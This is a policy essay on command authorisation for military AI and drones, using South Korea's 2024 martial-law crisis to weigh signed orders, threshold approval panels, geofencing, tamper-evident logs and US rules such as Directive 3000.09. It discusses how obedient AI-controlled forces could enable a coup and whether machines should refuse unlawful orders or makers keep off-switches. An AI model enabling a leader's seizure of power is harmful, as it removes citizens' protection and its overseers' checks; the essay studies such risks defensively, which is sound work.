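In October 2024 South Korea secretly flew military drones over Pyongyang. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court in Seoul sentenced the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, to 23 years in prison for ordering the flights, seven years less than the lower court's sentence. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused him of trying to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. The court called the plan highly reprehensible, according to Yonhap's *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). AP's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* reports that his lawyers said the flights were a response to thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons from the North.

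All four questions about a use of force would have had reassuring answers here. The order was genuine, it came from the head of the armed forces, a human had thought about it, and the drones went where he wanted. An authorisation chain would have approved the order at every step. Signatures can make such a case worse, because they leave less excuse for doubting or delaying an order lower down the chain, whether people or machines carry it out.

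### When nobody is left to refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed version of this worry in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The part of their argument that concerns armies has five steps:

1. A coup needs people. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help.
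2. Sufficiently advanced AI could control robots and drones that replace soldiers completely.
3. Armed forces will deploy such systems, despite their caution, for fear of falling behind a rival.
4. The designers may make these systems obey one person. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for this, and a war would cut short the scrutiny.
5. That person could then seize power without persuading a single soldier.

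The argument shows that such a coup would be possible, not that it is likely. It depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts, which the authors thought in April 2025 might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. But a plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept everyone else from intervening. The people who arm and recharge the drones could still refuse to prepare them for the next flight, but refusing would not stop drones already in the air.

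Human refusal is also a less reliable check than the first step suggests. The same report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in nearly all of them enough soldiers must have cooperated. The check has worked best in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so those countries have the most to lose if AI replaces soldiers who could refuse.

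Cryptography matters at the step about obedience. The authors don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because they expect pressure to make the systems follow the law. They worry about a system trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Signed orders would help stop hackers from taking over an automated army, another route to a coup that the report describes. But if every chain of signatures starts from one leader's key, the army will obey that leader more dependably than any human army would.

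### Seoul, 3 December 2024

Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. The National Assembly had the power to demand an end to it, so he sent troops and police to stop lawmakers from voting. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), a translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling against him, includes his order to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". The lawmakers voted at 01:02, before anyone had carried out that order.

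Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes what several officers did in between:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang had to approve flights through Seoul's airspace. Starting at 22:46, he turned the troops' helicopters away three times because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. They reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, ordered to bring out the lawmakers, told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge and to wait for instructions.
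- Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of the army's 1st Corps, reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. The 1st Corps sent no troops, though other corps did.
- Colonel Yoon Bi-na and the six other members of her legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers.

Without Colonel Kim's refusals, the helicopters would have arrived about two hours before the vote instead of 82 minutes before it. Nobody can show that this delay decided the outcome. The Constitutional Court credited public resistance as well as the "passive execution of duties by the military and police". Many people did obey their orders, with police sealing off the Assembly and soldiers breaking windows to get in.

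A perfect authorisation chain would probably have helped Yoon. His order would have reached the colonels with every signature intact. An automatic airspace gate would have cleared the helicopters at 22:46, because Colonel Kim objected to their purpose, not their credentials. Drones sent in place of Colonel Cho's troops would have crossed the bridge. Detailed command records could also have exposed the reluctant officers while the outcome was still undecided. They resisted largely by being slow and vague, and a live log would have shown their superiors which unit had stopped and on whose orders.

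A chain built around the constitution might have done better. An article on ICONnect, a constitutional law blog, explains that the constitution requires the president to act in writing, with the countersignatures of the prime minister and the ministers concerned. The court found that Yoon had declared martial law without those countersignatures, so a system that required them would have rejected the declaration. But somebody would have had to build in the requirement beforehand, and Yoon could have tried to send the same troops under his ordinary powers of command.

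### Any three of five

Forethought's 2025 report recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto orders. The simplest way to build shared approval is to load five public keys into a machine and have it act only on an order with at least three valid signatures.

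A threshold signature produces the same effect with a single signature. Five people hold shares of one private key. Any three can sign together, and nobody ever holds the whole key. The arithmetic works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the private key is 42, and all sums wrap around at 97, so that only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The key is hidden in a formula with two random numbers, 17 and 5:

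f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x²

Each approver receives one value of the formula:

| Approver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 96 | 41 | 93 | 58 |

Three points fix a curve of this kind. Approvers 1, 2 and 3 could therefore recover the key, using multipliers that depend only on who takes part:

3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 1 × 41 = −55, which wraps around to 42

Approvers 2, 3 and 4 would get the same answer with different multipliers:

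6 × 96 − 8 × 41 + 3 × 93 = 527, which also wraps around to 42

Two approvers learn nothing, because all 97 possible keys fit their shares equally well.

The approvers should not recover the key itself, since the computer that did the sum could then sign alone. Some signature schemes avoid this because they use the key only by multiplying it by a number derived from the order. Suppose that number is 10. Approver 1 calculates 10 × 3 × 64 and gets 77 after wrapping around. Approver 2 gets 30 and approver 3 gets 22. These add up to 129, or 32 after wrapping around, which is the same result as multiplying the key, 42, by 10, but no one has had to work out the key. Real schemes use numbers of nearly 80 digits, and each approver adds a fresh random number to hide the share. The approvers' devices can also generate the shares jointly, so that no technician ever sees the key.

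A threshold signature suits a slow radio because it is short. With elliptic curves it takes 64 bytes, while three separate signatures take 192. Three separate ML-DSA-87 signatures would take 46 seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second. However, a basic threshold signature does not show which three people made it, and after an attempted coup, investigators would first want to know who approved the order. Separate signatures are better for that, unless the system also logs each person's contribution to the threshold signature.

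Requiring three of five approvers balances the risk that too few can be reached against the risk that enough will give in to an improper request. If each approver has an 80% chance of being reachable in time, at least three will be available 94% of the time, but all five only 33% of the time. If each has a 20% chance of giving in to an improper request, three or more will give in about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the approvers are independent, which is the hardest condition to meet. In the Pyongyang case, the courts convicted the president, his defence minister and the head of the Defence Counterintelligence Command. If those three had been on a panel of five, the panel would have approved the flights.

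So at least three of the five approvers should be people the president cannot appoint or dismiss, such as the speaker of parliament or a senior judge. Replacing an approver should also require three signatures and a waiting period. Otherwise a president could immediately replace reluctant approvers with friends. These rules don't help if the president also controls the engineers who install the checking software.

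An enemy can disable the same panel by killing or cutting off three approvers, because the other two could not authorise anything alone. The nuclear two-person rule avoids this problem at the top because it does not apply to the president. A country could exempt defence against a foreign attack, but this would give a dishonest leader a reason to invent an attack.

The delay in combat is less of a problem than it first appears, because a panel can approve the limits of a mission once, as the colonel did for her patrol, and the drones can then act within them in seconds. By contrast, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on Congress to set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements. That would delay individual attacks, so it would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles.

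### Limits on force and place

Forethought's 2026 list *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests two further limits for autonomous weapons: a cap on how much force any one person can command, and geofencing. It mentions both only briefly, so the details are still to be worked out.

A cap could work by dividing the keys. Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones and assigns 500 to each of 20 commanders, with every drone obeying only its own commander's key. A president who wanted 5,000 drones in the capital would have to persuade ten commanders, any of whom could refuse or warn the others. This would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide. Nobody knows how small each group must be, though, since a few hundred drones might be enough to hold a parliament building. Dividing the keys could also weaken the army in battle, because if a commander died,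 500 drones would stand idle until someone gave them a new key.

Geographic limits are easier to write. In July 2025 South Korea changed its martial law rules to bar soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). A drone could apply that rule with a map of the grounds and the Speaker's public key to verify approval. Without that approval, it would stop at the fence no matter who had ordered it in. The amendment also forbids other attempts to obstruct lawmakers, but that is much harder for a machine to check, because a drone could intimidate them from across the road.

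A broader reform stalled in May 2026, when the speaker of South Korea's parliament dropped a vote on a constitutional amendment after the opposition filibustered. The amendment would have required presidents to seek parliament's approval for martial law (Reuters, *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, 2026).

Applying all these limits only at home would answer the objections about delay and enemy vetoes, but it would not have covered the drones that Yoon sent over a foreign capital to help him take power at home. Requiring panel approval for peacetime flights across a hostile border might have covered them. That requirement would do little to hamper the military in a real war, because it would no longer apply.

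### Machines that judge the law

A machine could also refuse an unlawful order itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises this as rejecting illegal actions even when they would serve the people the agent works for. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe used the term "AI henchman" for the opposite, a perfectly loyal agent that is willing to break the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before giving an AI agent any official power, governments should verify that it will obey the law even when told not to.

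Human soldiers do not offer a clear standard to copy. According to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), American law presumes that military orders are lawful, and courts have protected disobedience only when an order is clearly unlawful. A machine held to that standard might well have refused to drag lawmakers out of their chamber, but it would probably have flown to Pyongyang, because the drone had only a route and a valid order. Prosecutors had to establish the flight's purpose from other evidence. Forethought's report adds that a leader could use AI to draft justifications that persuade the machine.

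In a constitutional crisis, officials and courts may disagree about what the law is. A machine that picks a side is exercising political power, and so is whoever trained it. This is the best reason not to rely on machine refusal alone.

*Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (Hwang, 2026) reports that South Korea's defence ministry is considering a procedure that would let service members object first, so that someone can assess the order's legality, and then refuse in specified cases. Opposition lawmakers fear that people would abuse the right and disrupt the chain of command. A machine could follow the same steps by pausing, logging its objection and referring the order to a lawyer outside the chain of command. A mistaken objection would then delay the mission rather than end it. In combat, however, a delay can get people killed, and an enemy who learned what triggered an objection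 would try to trigger one deliberately. The procedure therefore suits orders to use force against a country's own citizens better than battlefield orders.

Some critics object even to machines that judge correctly. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, argues that being stopped by a machine from breaking the law does not count as complying with it, because the machine has taken away the choice. Having that choice may matter to the commander's conscience, but the lawmakers behind the barricades would care more about whether the soldiers came in.

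*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) raises the more serious difficulty that even a weapon that followed the law perfectly might use all the force the law allowed. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but do not require them, and people sometimes hold back when they could lawfully fire. Won notes that the troops at the Assembly were heavily armed but fired no shots at citizens. Training a machine to follow the law would not by itself reproduce that restraint, so there is still a case for human approvers who can refuse a lawful order.

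### Who may read the logs

Preventive limits will sometimes fail, and then outsiders need evidence. Forethought's policy list proposes comprehensively logging the US government's use of AI and treating the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to outside bodies, such as congressional committees or a body like the secret court that rules on intelligence surveillance. The list also recommends letting national security whistleblowers talk to Congress and giving Congress's audit office more capacity to examine these AI systems.

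Military work is often classified, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to check it. AI companies often can't check it either, because many government contracts require "zero data retention", which means the vendor keeps no record of what users asked or what the model answered. The government may then hold the only copy. A vendor could keep salted hashes without learning any secrets, but it would need the customer's consent, and vendors have limited leverage. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions on military use in February 2026.

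Operating with allies further complicates access to the logs. The Cove notes that NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia was not among them. The log of a joint strike could therefore show acceptable conduct by one ally's standard and a breach by another's, and each government would have a reason to withhold its part of the log.

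Officers also have personal reasons to avoid keeping records. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, his former defence minister to 30 years and the former national police chief to 12. Yoon appealed. The court acquitted a retired colonel and a police official for lack of evidence that they had recognised the unlawful purpose and agreed to it, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. A good log would help someone like Colonel Kim prove that he refused, but it could incriminate anyone who went along, and those people may control the server.

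South Korea's martial law records illustrate the incentive. ICONnect's article found that no minutes existed of the cabinet meeting, which reportedly lasted five minutes. South Korea's Supreme Court later upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for offences that included falsifying the official proclamation to hide the lack of proper deliberation and then destroying it. A hash filed with the parliament and the courts that night would have exposed any later substitute but could not have restored the missing text.

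One court had to rely on security footage instead. Financial News (2026) describes video from the presidential office in which the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, makes four chopping motions with his hand. Yoon makes a similar gesture, and Lee nods. The judges took the gestures to mean cutting off electricity and water. They cited them among their reasons for disbelieving Lee's testimony that he had never discussed such cuts with the prime minister.

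Public access to records of American strikes depends heavily on outside pressure. In July 2007 a US helicopter crew in Baghdad killed two Reuters employees and several other people. Reuters requested the gun-camera video under the Freedom of Information Act but did not get it, and the public saw it only when WikiLeaks published a leaked copy in 2010. The New York Times reported in 2021 that officials had delayed and classified reports about a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, that killed dozens of people. It also reported that an inspector general's findings were released with no mention of the strike. The military released video of the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, after the Times sued for it.

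A more recent dispute was about the order itself. In September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean, then killed two survivors in a second attack. Press reports said the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given a spoken order to kill everyone aboard, which he denied. An article in Lawfare argues that such an order would have been illegal and that the admiral in charge should have disobeyed it. It also points out that American law is far from clear about what makes an order unlawful.

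The Pentagon showed lawmakers footage of the second attack but refused to publish it in full. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence bill to withhold part of Hegseth's travel budget until its armed services committees received the unedited videos. Forethought's list recommends using the same bill to pass rules on military AI, because Congress has to pass it every year.

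## What military buyers require now

Lawmakers would have to fight for strike footage less often if the rules for buying weapons required suppliers to build in good records. Suppliers rarely add features that no customer has asked for, and the published military AI policies of the United States and its main allies do not mention signed orders or tamper-evident logs by name. These policies cover human judgment, the hardest of the four things to record, in much more detail than an order's source and the authority behind it, which a machine can check. The closest thing to a requirement for signed orders and tamper-evident logs is in general cybersecurity rules, which were not written with targeting in mind.

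### Directive 3000.09, question by question

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The latest public version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", describes what a weapon's design must allow. A console that offers a colonel a video and a list of protected sites would meet this requirement even if she never opened either. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials confirm that its controls, training and doctrine make judgment possible, but the directive does not ask for evidence that anyone exercised it in a particular strike. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that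 the phrase has also lacked a clear definition.

The directive addresses the source of an order by requiring "anti-tamper mechanisms" and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could do, but it leaves the method to the designers. A small drone might meet the requirement with a shared secret key, and a large one might meet it with certified link encryption.

The directive is weakest on authority. It requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before development, and three again before fielding. It also requires the people who use these weapons to follow the law and the rules of engagement. If a major exceeds his authority with an approved weapon, he breaks those rules, but the directive does not require the weapon to detect the violation.

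The strongest provision requires a weapon to complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. These limits are close to those in the captain's patrol order, but they need not be signed. A weapon would still comply if its limits were in an unsigned file that a technician typed an hour before launch.

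Designers must also use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. A system might meet this requirement without keeping logs, since an auditor could examine how engineers trained a classifier and still have no record of what it did in operation. The directive does provide for collecting data after a weapon's first operational tests, mainly to check that software changes have not weakened its safety features.

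The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it appears not to cover targeting software. If Maven recommends a building as a target and a piloted jet bombs it, no autonomous weapon is involved. CSIS argues for treating the whole process from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would close this gap.

The directive allows autonomous weapons and explains how to get one approved, but officials have sometimes described it as stricter than that. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official also said that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That principle is sound, but it makes proof of who did what more important.

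### The lost-link rule that disappeared

The 2012 version of the directive required designers to ensure that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not choose and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence.

The Pentagon used to prohibit drones that start choosing their own targets when their link drops. Such a drone now normally needs the senior review, because it has an autonomous mode. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A provision drafted in Congress, summarised by the policy database AGORA, would require the defence secretary to report any waiver within 30 days, with its reason and expected duration.

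The 2023 directive also requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures caused by jamming and degraded communications, among other causes. It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Campbell's schedule for shrinking a machine's authority would fit this wording, as would a drone that kept its full authority for the whole flight, if its commander had intended that. The directive doesn't address cases where the commander has cancelled an order but the drone still holds it.

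### A rewrite that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update was to ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that it could radically change the American approach.

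The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a version without releasing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the public standard, and people outside the government cannot tell what has changed. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the policy may stay secret even if the Pentagon publishes a new directive.

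The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Because the chain consists of individuals, software cannot be part of it, so a program that approves a strike in a captain's name would not satisfy the definition. The reference to a lawful objective implies that an order to storm a parliament does not come through the chain of command, even if its signatures are genuine.

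A drone could respect the chain of command by obeying whoever controls it, or by refusing any order it cannot trace to an officer with the necessary authority, which would amount to an authorisation chain. The memorandum does not specify which approach to use. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system's operation and outcomes, but it does not require anyone to record what the monitoring found.

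It also rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its attached guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Senate's defence bill would put a similar prohibition into law.

### Who can switch the software off

The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the approval condition covers all of these acts or only modification. If it covers only modification, a company could not keep an off switch even with the government's consent.

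This clause arose from a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

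The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use lawful tools, and that soldiers can't depend on software whose maker might withdraw it. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. Both concerns are reasonable. A supplier that can shut off its software could endanger troops during a battle, but its refusal may also be one of the few outside checks on a use that the law does not yet adequately cover.

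The word "capability" in the memorandum demands more than a promise. A contract can forbid a company from switching off a model, but if the model runs on the company's servers, the company still can. Removing the capability means changing who holds the machines and the keys:

| What the company controls | What it could do | What would remove the capability |
|---|---|---|
| The servers that run the model | Stop answering requests | A copy on government machines |
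| A licence that needs online renewal | Let it lapse | A licence with no remote check |
| The private key that signs updates | Install a changed model | A second, government signature on every update |
| The model's training | Teach it to refuse certain tasks | Independent testing, retraining rights or another supplier |

If every update needed signatures from both the company and the government, neither could change the model alone. Urgent repairs would depend on the company's cooperation, so the government would probably want a root key that could replace the company's. Whoever held that root key could alter the software without the company noticing. The memorandum protects the chain of command from suppliers but has no comparable safeguard against an official who misuses the keys.

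A maker's control over a model is hardest to remove when it comes from training. A model that refuses a task because of how its maker trained it has arguably "prevented use", even though nobody switched anything off. The memorandum also requires AI systems to operate lawfully, so refusing an unlawful order seems compatible with it. But a government that considers its order lawful will see the refusal as a defect in the product.

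Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors, and waivers last at most a year. The Senate Armed Services Committee is also seeking control over suppliers, through provisions that would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and make contractors justify restrictions on technical data.

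Allies that buy American software would still depend on a foreign party if Washington held the root key. An Australian commander, for example, would depend on an American official instead of an American company, and the memorandum does nothing to reduce that dependence.

### Security rules that reach the logs

Directive 3000.09 refers designers to the Pentagon's general cybersecurity instruction, which relies on a catalogue of security controls from NIST. For systems where tampering would do the most damage, the catalogue's default list includes cryptographic protection of audit records. It also includes "non-repudiation", meaning evidence that a particular person took a particular action, such as approving a request. Digital signatures are a standard way to provide this evidence. A careful buyer could read these two controls together as a requirement for signed approvals and a tamper-evident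 log.

Few buyers are likely to go that far unless they are told to more directly. Officials can tailor the list to each system, and somebody has to choose which events to audit, usually logins, failed passwords and changes to settings. Even a perfectly protected log of these events would not show that the software had raised its estimate of civilian deaths at a warehouse from zero to six.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, extends the security approach to AI. The Pentagon has to write a framework for securing the AI it buys and then put the requirements into contracts. The framework has to cover poisoned training data, tampering, theft, disloyal insiders, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. These measures would help an investigator establish whether someone had altered a model before a strike. Section 1513 does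 not require signed orders, and the monitoring need not produce a tamper-evident log of targeting decisions.

The Pentagon's zero-trust programme comes closer to establishing who did what. Its 2022 strategy required every part of the department to complete 91 activities by 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. Networks must recheck users and devices, give them only the access they need and record what they do. The same controls could check that a colonel may approve strikes on buildings if someone entered the limits of her authority, but as written they govern only her access to software and data. The programme also doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

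A prototype of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system fell far short of that standard. The system is meant to replace the software that commanders use to see the battlefield and direct units. Anduril led the team that built the prototype, which included Palantir and Microsoft. In a memo dated 5 September 2025, which Breaking Defense and Reuters reported the following month, the Army's chief technology officer called the prototype "very high risk".

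According to the memo, anyone authorised to use the prototype could reach all of its applications and data, regardless of their clearance or what their job required. The Army could not see what users were doing. It had not run its security checks on outside companies' applications, one of which contained 25 serious flaws.

The Army replied that such reviews exist to find faults early, and said in October that it had mitigated the critical ones. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. These are fair points about a prototype, and the review found the faults before the system was used in combat.

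Still, access control and user logging are among the first things that zero trust requires, and the builders had left both until later. A log added later contains no record of what happened before it. And if anyone who can log in can open the targeting application, even a complete log of approvals doesn't establish that the people approving were authorised to.

### The record-keeping rule in Congress

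The most direct American demand for strike records is in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June 2026. It would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep "records of relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are good enough for a review after an engagement.

The bill would also create a central store of incident reports, modelled on the systems that airlines and air forces use to learn from near misses. Staff would have to report cases where a machine picked a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. This provision is valuable because an officer who rejects a wrongly flagged pickup truck has found evidence of a fault in the classifier, which today may go unreported.

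As a demand for command provenance, the bill has some large gaps:

- It applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which a builder of cheap drones could stretch a long way.
- It does not protect the records from the people who keep them, set a retention period or let outsiders see them. Congress would get classified briefings on trends twice a year.
- It calls for records of "decision logic", but a neural network may have no logic that a person can read.
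- It calls for manual control when a weapon is jammed, "when appropriate given system design". Nobody can steer a drone by radio when the radio is the thing that the enemy is jamming.

The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of this on 10 June in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but Liang reports that it also takes substantial parts of Kelly's, including the records and the incident store. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work as expected against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

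Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes another part of the draft, which would essentially ban the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Directive 3000.09 has similar wording, but the draft would limit how the military uses a weapon as well as how engineers design it. A commander accused of breaking such a law would want evidence that a person had exercised judgment about the strike.

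The House took a lighter approach, with a draft that told the Pentagon to update its directive and left most details to the department. The draft went further than the directive in one respect, by providing for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software such as Maven and could call for records of its recommendations, but the provision as the magazine describes it does not require them.

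Both chambers released new versions of the defence bill on 8 December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has sections on making small drones work together, on standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot drones down, and on hardening weapons against cyberattack. A common format for signed orders would fit naturally in those sections. Until Congress agrees on a text and the president signs it, none of these proposals binds the Pentagon.

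### Allies, rivals and Ukraine's video points

Britain's rule is Joint Service Publication 936, of November 2024. The Cove summarises its standard as "appropriate human oversight", while the term in wider British policy is "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement suited to the context. The publication concentrates on institutions, making named senior officers answerable for the AI in their part of the ministry and requiring project teams to assess its ethical and safety risks throughout its life. An inquiry could therefore find out who accepted the risk of a system, but would need other records to learn who ordered a particular strike.

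NATO's principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, pair traceability with explainability. They call for AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for reviewing and validating it. Like the American directive's requirement for auditable technology, this principle mostly concerns how a system works, so an alliance member could comply without recording any commander's approval.

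Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper describes human control as accumulating over a weapon's life, from legal review and design through testing and training to the rules of engagement and the targeting procedures for a mission. This is more realistic than picturing a single person pressing a button, but it makes responsibility harder to trace, because hundreds of people may each have exercised a little control. An authorisation chain would suit this approach, since the tester, the lawyer and the commander could each sign for their own stage, but the paper doesn't propose one.

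China told the same talks in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons should always remain under human control, so that people can suspend them at any time. Russia holds that states can maintain control by limiting a weapon's targets, operating time and area of operation, and by being able to deactivate it. A machine can check limits of this kind, but neither country offers outsiders a way to confirm that its weapons observe them. The Israeli military's response to the allegations about Lavender likewise described a duty to examine every target, but no duty to prove that the examination took place.

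Ukraine has a large system of strike records that grew out of a reward scheme. Drone units upload video of their hits, staff verify it, and the units earn points that they can spend on new drones and other equipment through a government marketplace. A unit earns no points for a strike it doesn't record, which gives it a much stronger incentive to keep records than a directive would.

The scheme produces biased evidence. Crews earn points for destroying a tank but not a farmer's pickup, so they have no reason to upload video of the pickup. The recordings also show what the drone hit but not who ordered the attack. An army could correct part of this by issuing points only to units that account for every drone they launch, including those that miss.

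The published rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Questions it mainly addresses | Signed orders? | Tamper-evident logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Judgment, execution, some protection of the source | No | No |
| Memorandum 11 | Authority, in principle | No | No |
| Pentagon cybersecurity controls | Source, access to the system | Signed approvals possible on high-risk systems | Possible on high-risk systems |
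| Section 1513 | Whether someone altered the software | No | No, but monitoring required |
| Zero-trust target | Source, access to the system | No | Logs required, tamper evidence not specified |
| Senate records rule (proposed) | Judgment, execution | No | Records required, tamper evidence not specified |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Judgment, responsibility for the system | No | No |
| NATO principles | Judgment, how the system works | No | No |
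| Australia's system of control | Judgment and authority across a weapon's life | No | No |

### Buying faster than anyone can certify

In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots across the American armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets the timetable (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team planning the command is to discuss new buying powers with Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January. The command should reach an initial level of readiness by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

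Other approvals are getting shorter too. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* describes a memo intended to speed up the buying and fielding of weapons that shoot down drones. The directive already exempts many of these weapons from senior review if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle and an operator supervises them. Harper (2026) reports on separate guidance, which took effect on 8 September, in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Software that AI helps to write is likely to change more often, so a log that omits the software version becomes less useful.

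The safeguards still formally apply when the Pentagon buys weapons quickly. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing however the Pentagon buys a weapon, and it treats a prototype in operational use as fielded. The pressure to move fast will fall on the safeguards that leave room for discretion, such as waivers, the choice of security controls, and decisions about whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous. Logging is especially easy to postpone, as the Army's prototype showed, because it doesn't affect how well a weapon flies.

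The new command could also make the problem easier to solve. Today each service can choose its own keys, formats and logs. A single headquarters that buys for all of them could write one standard into its first contracts, when adding it costs least. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns authenticating orders or keeping records. But the command will have to deal with keys and identities anyway, because its planned readiness date is one day after the zero-trust deadline and nine months after the rule on quantum-resistant algorithms takes effect.

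Money is probably the weakest objection, because chips that hold keys are cheap and so is storage. If an army flew 5,000 drones a day for 20 minutes each and recorded video at four megabits a second, each flight would produce 600 megabytes, and a year of flights about 1,100 terabytes. At 50 dollars a terabyte, one copy would cost about 55,000 dollars. Moving the recordings from the front to the archive would be much more expensive than storing them.

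Certification may take longer than drone units can wait. Suppose a drone's software changes every two weeks to keep up with the enemy's jamming, and each review takes ten weeks. Soldiers would always fly a version ten to twelve weeks old, with about five newer ones awaiting approval. Kelly's bill would require retesting after any significant update, and Directive 3000.09 can require the whole system to be tested again after some changes.

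The best way to avoid repeatedly certifying the security-critical part is to keep it small and separate, as DARPA's engineers did on their helicopter. If the component that checks signatures and limits stays the same when the target-recognition software changes, reviewers can certify that component once and then concentrate on the target-recognition software. Buyers would have to specify this separation at the start.

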